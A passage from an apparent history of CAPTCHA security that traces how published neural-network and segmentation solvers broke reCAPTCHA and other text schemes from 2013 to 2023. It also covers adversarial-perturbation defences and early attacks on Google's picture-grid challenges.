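Decaptcha could not attempt two of the 15 schemes in the 2011 Stanford study, and reCAPTCHA was one of them. reCAPTCHA's strength also depended more directly than any other scheme's on the limits of OCR. Von Ahn's group at Carnegie Mellon launched it in 2007, and Google bought it in 2009. By the end of 2013, a Google team had trained a network that read its hardest images almost perfectly.

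### A test made of OCR's failures

Von Ahn estimated in the launch notice from Carnegie Mellon University that people solved 60 million or more CAPTCHAs a day at about ten seconds each, which came to more than 150,000 hours of work daily. He wanted people to use that time to read passages in old books that scanning software could not.

In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues describe a system that ran two OCR programs on each scanned page and flagged any word that the programs read differently or that was not in an English dictionary. About 96% of the flagged words had been misread by at least one program, while both had read 99.74% of the others correctly. Visitors saw a flagged word beside a control word and were graded on the control word. If they typed it correctly, the system treated their answer for the flagged word as a plausible reading. A flagged word could become a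 control word only if the first three people to see it agreed on a reading that neither OCR program had given.

Every control word was therefore one that two OCR programs had misread and three people had read alike. Such words made up about 4% of the words in the scanned books. A program that could solve a share p of the challenges could also read that share of these words in the books, so it would raise the accuracy of OCR by

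0.04 × p

In the group's test on 50 old New York Times articles, a standard OCR program read 83.5% of the words correctly. A program that solved half the reCAPTCHA challenges would add two percentage points, and a perfect solver would add only four. This is the hard-problem argument in its most literal form, since the designers could calculate the benefit of a solver. For Gimpy, they had to argue that a solver would be useful to somebody.

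Von Ahn and colleagues also expected reCAPTCHA's words to be hard for a program to learn. Other schemes drew their distortions from a limited set, so a program could train on them until it read them well. reCAPTCHA added its own distortion to faded ink and scanning noise, which nobody could model fully. The group reported that programs that had beaten other schemes solved none of the reCAPTCHA challenges, but this is weak evidence because those programs were written for the other schemes. Baecher and colleagues later solved between 6% and 13% of reCAPTCHA challenges by matching whole words.

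A test built this way gets weaker as OCR improves. An attacker whose OCR program is better than the two used to select the words can read some of the control words immediately. The operator can upgrade its own programs and discard the words they can now read, but this shrinks the supply and leaves a larger share of words that are too damaged for people to read. The system already dropped any word that six visitors had rejected. The added distortion was meant to protect against OCR slightly better than the operator's, and it could not protect against much better OCR without making the words unreadable for people. Every word that visitors deciphered also became a labeled example of text that OCR had misread, which is useful for training better OCR.

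In practice, reCAPTCHA's link to old books weakened before OCR could read its images. In 2010 a Google spokesperson told Dark Reading, in *Researcher Cracks ReCAPTCHA*, that the company had strengthened its verification words before and after a researcher published an attack. By 2014 *The End is Nigh* called the version with English words an older one, and Google's researchers described the text they tested as synthetic. So the images that programs eventually learned to read had artificial distortions, the kind that von Ahn and colleagues had considered learnable.

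### One network for the whole string

The Google program came out of work on reading house numbers in street photographs taken for Google's maps, described in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013). Earlier systems found the number, separated the digits and recognized each one in turn. The Google team trained a single network to do all three. It was a convolutional network like the one Chellapilla and Simard used in 2004, but with up to eleven hidden layers instead of a few.

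The network takes in the whole picture and gives several answers at once. One is the length of the number, from zero to five digits or "more than five". The others are the first digit, the second digit and so on up to the fifth. Each answer is a set of probabilities, and the program multiplies them:

P(string) = P(length is n) × P(first digit) × … × P(nth digit)

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with invented probabilities for a photograph of the number 175 beside a door. The door's edge looks a little like another digit, so the network puts the probability of three digits at 90% and of four at 9%. It gives 90% to each of the 1, the 7 and the 5, so the string 175 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. If the door's edge is a fourth digit, it is most likely a 1, at 20%, so 1751 scores 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.3%. The program answers 175 because it has the higher score.

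The program never draws a line between the 1 and the 7. It learns from examples which strokes belong to which digit, without a hand-written routine. Nobody had found a good rule for separating crowded letters, and a network trained on enough crowded strings does not need one.

Goodfellow and colleagues think that the network's early layers find and separate the digits and the later ones recognize them. To test whether depth mattered, they trained networks with different numbers of layers. The deeper networks did better, and a shallow network did not match them even when given more adjustable weights. These results fit their explanation but don't establish what each layer does.

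On a public collection of about 200,000 house numbers, the network read 96.03% of the test numbers without an error. Human transcribers were about 98% accurate, and the network matched that when it skipped the roughly 4% of images where its confidence was lowest. It read 91% correctly on Google's harder internal collection, which had tens of millions of numbers from more than a dozen countries. Google used the system to read close to 100 million street numbers for its maps.

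The team then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA images. The network read one of the two words, up to eight characters long, and had to get capitals and small letters right. After training on millions of images, it solved 99.8% of 100,000 test images. If all the words had eight characters and errors were independent, it would have misread about one character in 4,000. Microsoft's 2004 network had misread between 4% and 18% of characters that another program had already separated.

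The network did better on the CAPTCHAs than on the house numbers, even though CAPTCHAs are designed to be hard for programs. Photographs vary in uncontrolled ways, and some of the house-number labels were wrong. CAPTCHA distortions come from a program that can generate as many training examples as needed.

Google's work on reCAPTCHA is the best evidence so far for the view that machine vision beat the text CAPTCHA. The team retrained a method for reading street numbers instead of looking for a regularity in reCAPTCHA, as Yan and El Ahmad had done with Microsoft's scheme. The work also comes closest to what von Ahn and colleagues promised in 2003, that breaking a CAPTCHA would solve a useful problem, although here the useful problem came first. The main reservation is that Google ran the service and could collect millions of its images with answers for training, while an outsider would have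 had to pay people to label them.

Google's paper concedes that the usefulness of distorted text as a test on its own is "significantly diminished", but denies that reCAPTCHA as a whole had become less effective, because the service also weighed other evidence about the visitor. Google had already started to act on this with its digit-only scheme, which it announced in October 2013, as Owano (2013) reported in *reCAPTCHA eases up on the human eye*.

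On April 16, 2014, Google publicized the work in a blog post, *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter*. Its main conclusion, quoted in BGR's *New Google Technology Tears Apart CAPTCHA Puzzles*, was that typing the answer to a distorted image "should not be the only factor" in telling a person from a machine. The product manager, Vinay Shet, also wrote that reading the text correctly did not mean that reCAPTCHA itself was "broken or ineffective", as quoted in New Atlas' *Google Street View tech can solve CAPTCHA puzzles*. This was fair, since reCAPTCHA was about to replace most of its text with a checkbox, but Shet was also conceding that the text no longer did what von Ahn's group had built it to do.

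### Scoring every possible cut

Bursztein, Mitchell and two colleagues, from Google and Stanford, reached a similar result with far less data. *The End is Nigh* describes their method for schemes that relied at least partly on crowding.

A two-stage solver cuts the text into pieces before recognizing any of them. If a cut is in the wrong place, the recognizer receives half a letter, or a letter and a half, and the mistake can't be corrected. The new program waits until after recognition to choose between cuts. It follows the upper and lower outlines of the text and marks possible cuts where they bend, since a bend often marks a join between letters. Most of these cuts are wrong. The program then collects every piece that lies between two cuts and has a plausible width for a character, and a recognizer gives each piece a letter and a confidence score. A reading is a chain of pieces that runs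 from one end of the text to the other.

Suppose a crowded image could be "dog" or "clog". A two-stage solver that fails to cut between the "c" and the "l" cannot reach "clog", but the new program scores both words. Several slightly different sets of cuts may lead to the same word, so the program weights each set by confidence and adds the weights for each word. If three sets give "clog" with weights of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, and one gives "dog" with 0.4, the program chooses "clog" by 0.75 to 0.4, even though the set with the highest weight gives "dog".

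Chellapilla and Simard had outlined a similar approach in 2004 but had no results for it. One obstacle was computing time, because the number of chains grows exponentially with the length of the text. Early versions of the 2014 program could take nine hours on a 12-letter challenge. The group made the program practical by discarding unlikely cuts early. On Baidu's four-character scheme, this reduced the time from 246 seconds to 3.9 but also lowered the success rate from 21% to 17%. For longer challenges, the program chose a couple of letters at a time instead of comparing complete chains.

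The group also had people correct the program during training. When it misread a piece between two pieces it had read correctly, a person judged whether the cut or the recognition was at fault. If it was the recognition, the piece became a training example. The table gives the best result for each scheme with and without these corrections. The earlier attacks all used two-stage solvers, and four of them are Decaptcha's results from 2011.

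| Scheme | Best earlier attack cited | New program, no corrections | New program, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (2011) | 5% | 17.27% | 38.68% |
| Baidu (2013) | 51% | not given | 55.22% |
| CNN | 16% | 46.40% | 51.09% |
| eBay | 43% | 40.14% | 51.39% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011) | 40.4% | 19.86% | 22.67% |
| reCAPTCHA (2013) | not given | 20% | 22.34% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 27.02% | 28.29% |
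| Yahoo | not given | 2.72% | 5.33% |

The paper gives conflicting success rates for reCAPTCHA. Its abstract, which Google's publication page repeats, gives 33.34%. The introduction and the results table both give 22.67% for the 2011 version and 22.34% for the 2013 version, and 33.34% does not appear in the table. The table is more reliable, and the 33.34% is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. All three rates are far above the 1% standard.

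The group broke all eight schemes with one program, which it did not adjust between them. The program trained on well under 1,000 challenges per scheme and took about six seconds per challenge on a laptop. People need about 2.6 seconds to get started and another second per character, so they are slightly slower on a six-character challenge.

The recognizer was a version of k-nearest neighbors, the same simple method that Decaptcha had used, with extra weight on the pixels near the middle of a piece because the edges often belong to a neighboring letter. Better recognition of single characters therefore explains little of the progress since 2011. The program's advantage came from using recognition to decide where to cut. The improvement was largest on Baidu and CNN, which used both lines and touching letters, and it was already large there before anyone corrected the program. On eBay, without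 the corrections, the new program did slightly worse than Decaptcha, which had exploited the fixed number of digits. So combining segmentation and recognition helped most where the cuts were hard to guess.

However, a two-stage solver that another group had built for the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA solved 40.4% of its challenges, nearly twice as many as the new program. But the two-stage solver's designers acknowledged that it could not solve CNN's CAPTCHAs.

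Length explains much of the gap between the program's success rates on Baidu (38.68%) and Yahoo (5.33%). Baidu's challenges had four characters and Yahoo's had about eight. If the characters were equally hard, the program would have solved about 15% of Yahoo's challenges (0.3868 × 0.3868). Longer strings gave little protection against a recognizer that read 99% of characters correctly, but this program was far less accurate.

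Baidu and reCAPTCHA both changed their designs between 2011 and 2013. reCAPTCHA distorted its text more aggressively, which made almost no difference to the program's success rate. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the program's success rate on its CAPTCHAs rose from 39% to 55%.

To compare the program with people, the group generated challenges of six random letters in one plain font and varied only the spacing, from letters that just touched to letters that overlapped by seven pixels. Workers on Mechanical Turk solved 2,000 challenges at each of the eight settings. At every setting, people and the program scored too close together for a reliable test, and spacing tight enough to push the program's success rate close to zero pushed people's below 20%. The same researchers' larger study of human solvers also found that accuracy fell sharply once letters overlapped. The spacing experiment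 tested only crowding, so it doesn't show whether some combination of defenses would have separated people from programs better.

Bursztein and his colleagues had no easy fix to offer but published anyway, after warning the companies concerned. They argued that their program was so complicated that copying it would cost an attacker more than hiring cheap workers to solve CAPTCHAs by hand. They also thought the details would help industry and universities design better tests, especially since others had announced similar results without explaining their methods. The cost argument is sound for anyone who needs a modest number of solutions. It is weaker for a large operation, because workers charge for every challenge, while a program costs almost nothing to run once written.

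The group also tried deep networks with other collaborators and found that they did as well or better, and much better on some reCAPTCHA images when the training sets were large. The 99.8% and 22% results come from different images, so the gap between them does not show exactly how much the deep network added. The network also had thousands of times more examples to learn from, which probably explains a large part of the gap.

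### Vicarious and learning from a few letters

The unexplained results apparently came from Vicarious, a San Francisco company that D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded in 2010 to build AI on principles borrowed from the brain. In October 2013 it announced that its software could solve the big providers' CAPTCHAs up to 90% of the time, but it published no paper. In the Scientific American article *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, George said that publishing could be "very constraining", and Phoenix added that the company did not want to give spammers ideas. An outside researcher quoted in the article thought the work was probably a good advance but said he would need to know more. Von Ahn was less impressed and said he saw such claims every few months.

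George and his colleagues published the details in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (*Science*, October 2017). Their program, the recursive cortical network, contains a model of how letters produce an image. It builds each letter from small pieces of outline grouped into larger ones, and handles the color or texture inside the outline separately. To read an image, it searches for the arrangement of letters that best explains it.

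The program uses evidence from the image to suggest letters, then checks them against the rest of the image. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, give the example of a shape that looks locally like an "m". When the program considers the neighboring strokes, it finds that "un" explains the image better and drops the "m". Like Bursztein's program, it uses the whole string to determine where one letter ends. But unlike a program that cuts the image into strips, it can also work out that one letter partly hides another.

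George and his colleagues chose CAPTCHAs as a test because people can read a new style without practicing on it. The network that Goodfellow's team had trained could not do this. George's team objected in *Science* that a recent deep-learning approach needed "millions of labeled examples" for a single style (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2017).

According to GI-Radar, the Vicarious program solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA challenges, 64.4% of those from the commercial supplier BotDetect, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. For reCAPTCHA it learned from five clean, undistorted examples of each character. According to the paper, rival networks' training sets were 50,000 times as large. If the program learned 52 capital and small letters, it used 260 images and the rival networks 13 million, which is consistent with the "millions" Goodfellow and colleagues reported. The 300-fold figure in the paper's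 abstract is for a different task, reading text in photographs.

The 90% figure from 2013 is compatible with the 57% to 67% from 2017. In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company said it could reach up to 90% when it optimized a model for one style. The lower figures are more interesting because the program achieved them with very little training data and no segmentation routine for any particular scheme. They had little practical importance for reCAPTCHA, since by 2017 Google had moved most visitors to its checkbox. Google shut down the original version in March 2018.

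Research soon showed that ordinary neural networks did not need enormous training sets, contrary to an earlier claim. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) used the reCAPTCHA images that Vicarious had collected, 500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They randomly stretched and bent the training images to add variety.

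| Solver | Share of reCAPTCHA test images solved |
|---|---|
| Vicarious's program | 66.6% |
| Yousef and colleagues, without the altered images | 78.3% |
| Yousef and colleagues, with the altered images | 87.7% |
| People, as measured by Vicarious | 87.4% |

The last two figures are too close to show a real difference with 5,000 images, so the network did about as well as people. It also had to get capitals right, which Vicarious had not required of its program or of the people. The comparison is a little unfair to Vicarious, whose program learned its letters from clean examples, while Yousef and colleagues trained on real challenges. This difference hardly matters to a website, because one person taking ten seconds per challenge can label 500 of them in under an hour and a half.

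Human accuracy of 87.4% is also well below the 96.1% that von Ahn and colleagues reported in 2008 from more than a billion answers. The two groups measured accuracy differently, and the images had changed, but we would expect a fall if Google had to keep distorting the text more heavily to stay ahead of programs.

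## Neural networks that read the whole image, 2015 to 2023

Among the one-step solvers of 2013 and 2014, Google's network needed millions of labeled images, and the program that Bursztein and his colleagues built needed elaborate rules for placing cuts. Over the next few years, researchers removed the need for most of the rules, and then for most of the labeled images.

### One attack on ten schemes

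In February 2016, Gao and colleagues, including Jeff Yan, presented a single attack on the text CAPTCHAs of the 20 most popular websites, which used ten schemes in total. Yan had written in 2008 that he doubted a universal segmentation attack existed. The team wrote that the result surprised even them.

The program passes each image through filters that each respond to strokes in one direction, either horizontal, vertical or along one of the two diagonals. John Daugman had used related filters to recognize people by their irises. The filters break the letters into strokes but don't show which strokes belong together, so the program tries joining neighboring pieces. It drops any combination too wide or too narrow to be a character, then uses a k-nearest-neighbors recognizer to assign each remaining combination a character and a confidence score. The answer is the chain of characters with the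 highest total score.

In the published example, the filters break a four-character Baidu challenge into 14 pieces. The recognizer reads the first three pieces as "s" (confidence 0.81). It reads the next three as "c" (0.75), or the next four as "d" (0.87). After three characters, "sdn" has a total confidence of 2.48 and "sck" has 2.00. The program outputs "sdn3", with a total of 3.32.

Like the 2014 program, this one chooses the letters and their boundaries at the same time. But the only image clean-up it needs is conversion to black and white, and the team used the same filter settings on every scheme. For each scheme, the team used 500 challenges as examples and tested the program on 500 others. They also tried a convolutional neural network in place of nearest neighbors.

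| Scheme | Solved with nearest neighbors | Solved with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (digits) | 77.2% | 38.4% |
| eBay | 58.8% | 32.6% |
| QQ | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Baidu | 44.2% | 46.6% |
| Amazon | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| Wikipedia | 23.8% | 20.4% |
| Taobao | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Microsoft | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| Sina | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Yahoo | 5.0% | 5.2% |

All ten schemes fail the 1% standard. The neural network did worse on eight of them, probably because 500 challenges contain only a few thousand characters. Microsoft's 2005 network, which matched or beat people, was trained on 90,000 characters.

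The highest score was on the digit scheme that Google had designed in 2013 to be easier for people. On the older reCAPTCHA, where Decaptcha had scored 0%, the attack solved 7.8%. When the team made Baidu's characters overlap by one, two and three more pixels, the success rate fell from 44.2% to 21.2%, 15.2% and 8.4%. Crowding was still the effective defense, but a designer could not crowd the characters enough to bring the success rate below 1% without driving visitors away.

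### Reading without cutting

Gao's program still assembled letters from pieces of the image. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (2015) describes a network built to read text in photographs without first separating the letters.

Its convolutional layers turn the image into a row of descriptions, one for each narrow vertical strip. Recurrent layers then pass information along the row, so the network can use neighbouring strips to interpret one from the middle of an "m". For each strip, the network assigns a probability to every possible character and to a blank, which means "no new character here".

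There are more strips than characters, so a final stage has to shorten the output. One method, connectionist temporal classification, merges neighboring repeats and then deletes the blanks. Suppose nine strips cover the string "k77p", with a dash for the blank:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Most probable output for each strip | k k – 7 7 – 7 p p |
| Merge neighboring repeats | k – 7 – 7 p |
| Delete blanks | k 7 7 p |

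The blank between the sevens keeps them apart. Without it, they would merge and the answer would be "k7p".

Many different outputs shorten to the same string, so the method adds up their probabilities. Take an image of a single "w" covered by two strips, and suppose the network gives "w" 45% and the blank 55% in each. Three outputs lead to "w":

- "w" in both strips: 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025
- "w" and then a blank: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475
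- a blank and then "w": 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475

The readings that give "w" add up to about 70%, against 30% for two blanks, so the answer is "w" even though the blank is more probable in each strip. The 2014 program had added up the weights of different cuts for the same reason.

During training, the program adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct string, or equivalently to reduce

loss = −log P(correct string)

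*Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018) explains that the training images for these networks need only the text as a label. Nobody has to mark where each letter starts and stops. The labeler looks at the image and types the text, as a visitor to the website does.

Other networks use attention instead of this shortening step. They output the answer one character at a time, and before each character they weight every strip and read mainly from those with the highest weights. Both kinds can read strings of varying length, whereas Google's 2013 house-number network had a separate output for each position up to a fixed maximum.

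These solvers have no separate segmentation step that could fail, so s drops out of the success formula s × rⁿ. Errors in locating where a letter ends now appear as wrong, missing or extra characters.

A network of this type can learn a simple scheme from few images. *Segmentation-Free Connectionist Temporal Classification Loss Based OCR Model for Text Captcha Classification* (Khatavkar, Velankar and Petkar, 2024) reports 95% of strings and 99.8% of characters correct, using a public set of 1,040 images split between training and testing. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if 5% of strings contain an error, a character error rate of 0.2% requires strings that average at least 25 characters. The string figure is the one that matters for breaking a CAPTCHA, and it probably rests on no more than about 200 test images.

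### Training images made by a program

A harder scheme needs far more training examples. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, produced nearly all of theirs with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator alters simple computer-drawn challenges to look like the real scheme, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these imitations from real challenges. Training adjusts each network to reduce its mistakes, and the team stopped when the discriminator caught fewer than 5% of the imitations.

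The program draws each imitation from a known answer, so no one has to label it by hand. For each scheme, the team trained a solver on 200,000 imitations and then adjusted its later layers using 500 real challenges, which one person could label in under two hours.

Ye and colleagues tested 33 schemes. Eleven were in use on 32 of the 50 most popular websites when the team collected its images in 2017 and 2018, and the rest came from earlier studies. The table gives the results for the eleven, each tested on 1,000 challenges.

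| Scheme | Trained on imitations only | After 500 real challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Sohu | 83% | 92% |
| eBay | 52% | 86.6% |
| JD | 60% | 86% |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 36.6% | 69.6% |
| Alipay | 23% | 61% |
| Qihu360 | 48.6% | 56% |
| Sina | 40.6% | 52.6% |
| Weibo | 4.7% | 44% |
| Baidu | 6% | 34% |
| Google | 0% | 3% |

The second column varies so much because some CAPTCHAs were imitated better than others. Google's fonts and distortions were hard to copy, and a solver trained on poor copies could not read the originals. A few hundred real images closed most of the gap for Wikipedia but very little of it for Google.

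The recognizer's design mattered much less. Ye and colleagues extended LeNet-5, an early network for reading single characters, and found that much newer networks did about as well. The improvement over Gao's neural network therefore came mostly from the training images.

Before the solver read an image, another pair of networks, trained for the task, removed lines and backgrounds, filled in hollow letters and widened the gaps between touching characters. In earlier attacks, programmers had to design a separate method for each defense, but here one network learned to deal with all of them from pairs of imitation CAPTCHAs, drawn with and without the defenses. The team's claim to bypass segmentation is therefore true in that programmers didn't have to design that step, but the solver still did something close to it.

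Several choices made the results look better. The team kept only challenges on which three paid labelers agreed, which would have removed some of the hardest. The solver also expected a fixed number of characters. A separate network predicted that number correctly for 89% of Wikipedia's challenges and 70% of Google's. If the main results assume that the solver knew the number, a full attack would solve about 69% of Wikipedia's challenges and 2% of Google's, both still above the 1% standard.

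Ye and colleagues also compared results from different versions of reCAPTCHA. They set their 87.4% on the 2011 version against 77.2% for Gao's attack, but Gao's figure was for the later digit scheme. Gao's attack had achieved only 7.8% on the older words, so the improvement was much larger than it appears in the paper's table. Generated images were not essential for reCAPTCHA, since Yousef and colleagues did equally well the same year with 500 real ones.

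Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs*, dropped the cleaning stage and trained a network with recurrent layers on whole images from ten popular websites. They still had to study each scheme's fonts, colors, angles and missing characters by hand to draw the first rough imitations. Yan and El Ahmad had looked for the same kind of regularity in 2007 and written a segmentation routine around it, but by 2020 an attacker needed it only to draw a passable copy.

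### What people could still do better

Ye and colleagues also tested the defenses one at a time on computer-generated challenges. Rotation barely hindered the solver, which read 99.55% of challenges even with characters turned by 60 degrees. With distortion alone, it read 92.9%. Overlap was the most effective defense, cutting the success rate to 65% at four pixels and 25.1% at ten. With every defense combined, the solver still read 46.3% of the challenges, which the team's own labelers had misread at the first attempt.

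Twenty volunteers then typed answers to 100 generated challenges of six kinds. On the easiest kind, people got 95.25% right and the solver 100%. On the hardest, with warped and overlapping letters, people got 68.75% and the solver 40%. People were therefore still better at reading badly distorted text in 2018, but websites could not use that advantage, because a test that hard would have turned away nearly a third of visitors and still often let the solver through.

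Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete* quotes lead author Guixin Ye: "websites should be abandoning captchas". According to the paper, however, the work did not necessarily mean the end of text CAPTCHAs, because they kept evolving.

### Perturbations aimed at networks

Designers needed a change to the image that would hinder programs more than people. Adversarial perturbations, which exploit a weakness in neural networks, seemed ideal. To make one, a designer with a copy of a network calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the score of the correct character, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction.

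Tiny shifts in an image's pixels can matter because their effects add up. As an invented example, suppose an image has 3,072 pixels and the shift in each one lowers the correct character's score by 0.002. Together the shifts lower it by about 6, which may be enough for another character to score higher. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.1. A person would see faint speckle in both cases.

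*A blessing in disguise* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 77 online workers and an OCR program could read single characters under eight levels each of random noise and adversarial perturbation. As random noise increased, people's accuracy fell steadily while the program's hardly fell. Adversarial perturbations lowered the program's accuracy but had little effect on people's.

Then they converted the perturbed images to black and white, as solvers had done since the earliest attacks, and the program's accuracy became nearly stable again. This conversion, called thresholding, discards the small differences in brightness that make up a perturbation. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) mentions an earlier type of noise, designed for pictures, that survives filtering but cannot be used for text.

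Zhang and colleagues responded by including filtering and thresholding in the calculation of the perturbation, so that it would still work after those steps. They also aimed it at every character in the string and at four different networks at once. The table gives the results for whole challenges after the solver had cleaned the images.

| Challenges | Reader | Original | Perturbed, ignoring clean-up | Perturbed, allowing for clean-up |
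|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Program | 100% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Easy | People | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Medium | Program | 91% | 58% | 0% |
| Medium | People | 73% | 67% | 65% |
| Hard | Program | 81% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard | People | 56% | 51% | 49% |

The easy challenges worked best, with people solving 94% of them and the program solving none. Microsoft's researchers had looked for such a gap in 2005 but failed to find it with warps and arcs. People did worse on the hard challenges, and the program solved 4%, which would still count as a break.

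*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports an even stronger result. Its design perturbs the characters and the background separately, and several kinds of solvers, including ones with countermeasures, read fewer than one in a million of its challenges. That rate probably wasn't measured directly, because being confident of it would take about three million failures in a row. It was probably calculated by multiplying the recognition rates of single characters, which underestimates how often solvers succeed when errors cluster.

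These results all depend on which network the attacker uses. The designer has to publish the image first, so the attacker can respond by choosing a different network, or by labeling some perturbed images and training on them until the network handles the perturbation like any other background. Ye's team made this argument in 2018. The team had shown that an attacker could build a new solver from 500 images, and expected that changing a few layers would often be enough to escape a perturbation.

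Two years later, much the same team proposed its own perturbation in *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2020). They first confirmed that a perturbation made for one network often failed against others, and found that their cleaning network could remove many earlier perturbations, which were visible to the eye. Their new generator altered only the parts of an image that several networks relied on, by amounts too small to notice. On 1,000 CAPTCHAs from Sohu, whose scheme they had found easiest to break, it greatly reduced the success of all six solvers.

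Changing the number or size of a solver's layers made little difference, contrary to the team's 2018 prediction. But the six solvers used the same network designs that the generator was built to mislead, so the test provides little evidence about other designs. Ye and colleagues conceded that an attacker could use a different design, and that the protection would weaken as better networks appeared.

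*A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*, by Xu, Yan and colleagues, reviewed these designs in November 2023. It presents perturbations as a way to resolve the conflict between security and ease of use, since heavier distortion had come to hinder people more than networks. It also lists defenses against perturbations as potential threats to these CAPTCHAs. An attacker can use any method that engineers develop to make ordinary image recognition more reliable.

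### Where text CAPTCHAs remained

Websites kept using text CAPTCHAs after researchers published these attacks. Ye's 2020 paper reports that 32 of the top 50 sites used them in April 2019, the same number as in the 2018 paper. Li and colleagues attribute this to cost, because text CAPTCHAs are easier to develop and maintain than other kinds.

Smaller sites also kept text CAPTCHAs. For *The Matter of Captchas*, presented in May 2024, Ousat, Schafir and colleagues searched lists of popular websites and login pages and found more than 3,000 sites with them on login, contact or comment pages. This is an undercount, because most of the addresses led to home pages, which rarely have a CAPTCHA, and the team sent each site only one request to avoid overloading it.

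About 29% of the CAPTCHAs were on sites in law and government, finance or health. In each of the four largest categories, roughly half the sites had more than 100,000 visits a month. Over 77% of the CAPTCHAs relied on simple colors or background noise, defenses that the Stanford group had told designers in 2011 to use only as decoration. Ousat and colleagues warned the site owners before publishing. A few replied, and others changed or removed the affected pages without comment.

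A weak CAPTCHA may still have given a small site some protection. Even when a solver needed only 500 labeled images per scheme, breaking a new scheme took an afternoon's work, and most small sites probably were not worth that effort. This protection ended with general vision models, which did not need training on each scheme.

Researchers had mostly moved on from text CAPTCHAs by then. In 2021 Gao, Gao and colleagues, again including Haichang Gao and Jeff Yan, wrote that the mainstream text schemes had been proven insecure and that designers were putting major effort into tests based on pictures.

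## Picture-selection CAPTCHAs, 2014 to 2024

Google began moving reCAPTCHA away from distorted text on December 3, 2014, a year after its own network read the hardest images with 99.8% accuracy. In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014) gave that result as the reason and wrote that distorted text "on its own, is no longer a dependable test."

The new version asked most visitors only to tick a box beside the words "I'm not a robot". Google's software studied visitors' behavior before, during and after the click, then either let them through or gave them a challenge. One new kind of challenge showed a grid of photographs and asked the visitor to select all those that matched a clue. Shet thought tapping photographs of cats or turkeys was much easier on a phone than typing distorted text. In one week, more than 60% of WordPress's traffic on reCAPTCHA and more than 80% of that at the games store Humble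 Bundle got the version without a puzzle.

Google kept some text challenges at first. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) found that easy text challenges became rarer over the six months after the launch, until pictures were the default. Google still gave the hardest text to visitors who had solved many challenges or whose browsers looked suspicious. Programs could already read this text and people found it difficult, so Sivakorn and colleagues inferred that Google was using it to slow down workers paid to solve CAPTCHAs.

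Google deprecated version 1, the text service, on May 2, 2016, according to its *Changelog*. In October 2017 it announced that it would shut version 1 down on March 31, 2018, and it logged the shutdown on April 1. Backit (2018), in *Google dismiss recaptcha v1*, asked on a Google forum whether the service was really shutting down. The reCAPTCHA support team confirmed it and cited the 99.8% result as the reason. The shutdown came more than four years after that result.

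### Separate photographs and tiles

A grid of nine separate photographs needs no segmentation, because the page shows where each one begins and ends, and the order of the answers doesn't matter. The segmentation success rate s in the formula s × rⁿ is therefore 1, and a program only has to decide whether each photograph shows the requested object. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves the whole grid 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

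Google's picture-selection CAPTCHA went against Microsoft's 2005 advice to make segmentation the hard part. Google relied on recognition again, presumably because photographs of cats vary far more than distorted copies of a letter. The new test also gave less protection against guessing, because nine yes-or-no decisions allow only 512 (2⁹) different answers, about as many as there were words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary.

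Another kind of grid shows one photograph cut into tiles, often 16, and asks for every tile that contains part of a bus, for example. The solver must again locate objects within an image. One tile may hold only a wheel or the edge of a mirror, which is hard to identify without seeing the rest. Another may hold a car and a traffic light as well as the target. With 16 tiles there are 65,536 possible answers, so blind guessing is no longer practical.

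Locating a bus is easier in one respect than locating crowded letters, because the program only has to identify which tiles the bus touches. The instruction also names the object to find. Vision researchers call this task object detection and had already published large collections of labeled photographs for it.

### Nine photographs and a lenient marker

Sivakorn and colleagues attacked the early version of the photograph grid, which showed a sample picture, nine candidates and usually a hint such as "wine". Their program labelled each picture, mainly using online image-recognition services, and chose the candidates whose labels best matched the hint. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking 19.2 seconds on average. In a separate test without any online services, it solved 41.57% in 20.9 seconds.

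Weak design accounts for part of this. reCAPTCHA accepted an answer that contained every correct photograph and one wrong one, and 74% of the challenges had only two correct photographs. There are 84 ways to pick three photographs from nine, and seven of them include both correct ones. Someone who picked three at random would have passed at least 6% of the time (0.74 × 7/84), enough for the scheme to count as broken by both the 0.01% and the 1% standards. In a simulation on 700 saved challenges, the best labeling service chose exactly the right photographs in 40% but would have passed about 61% under Google's marking.

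Google also reused its pictures. Six pairs of challenges among the 700 were identical, and the researchers thought repeated images partly explained why the live attack did better than the simulation. Ten kinds of object covered more than 91% of the challenges, so a solver had a short list of possible subjects, much like the short list of words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary.

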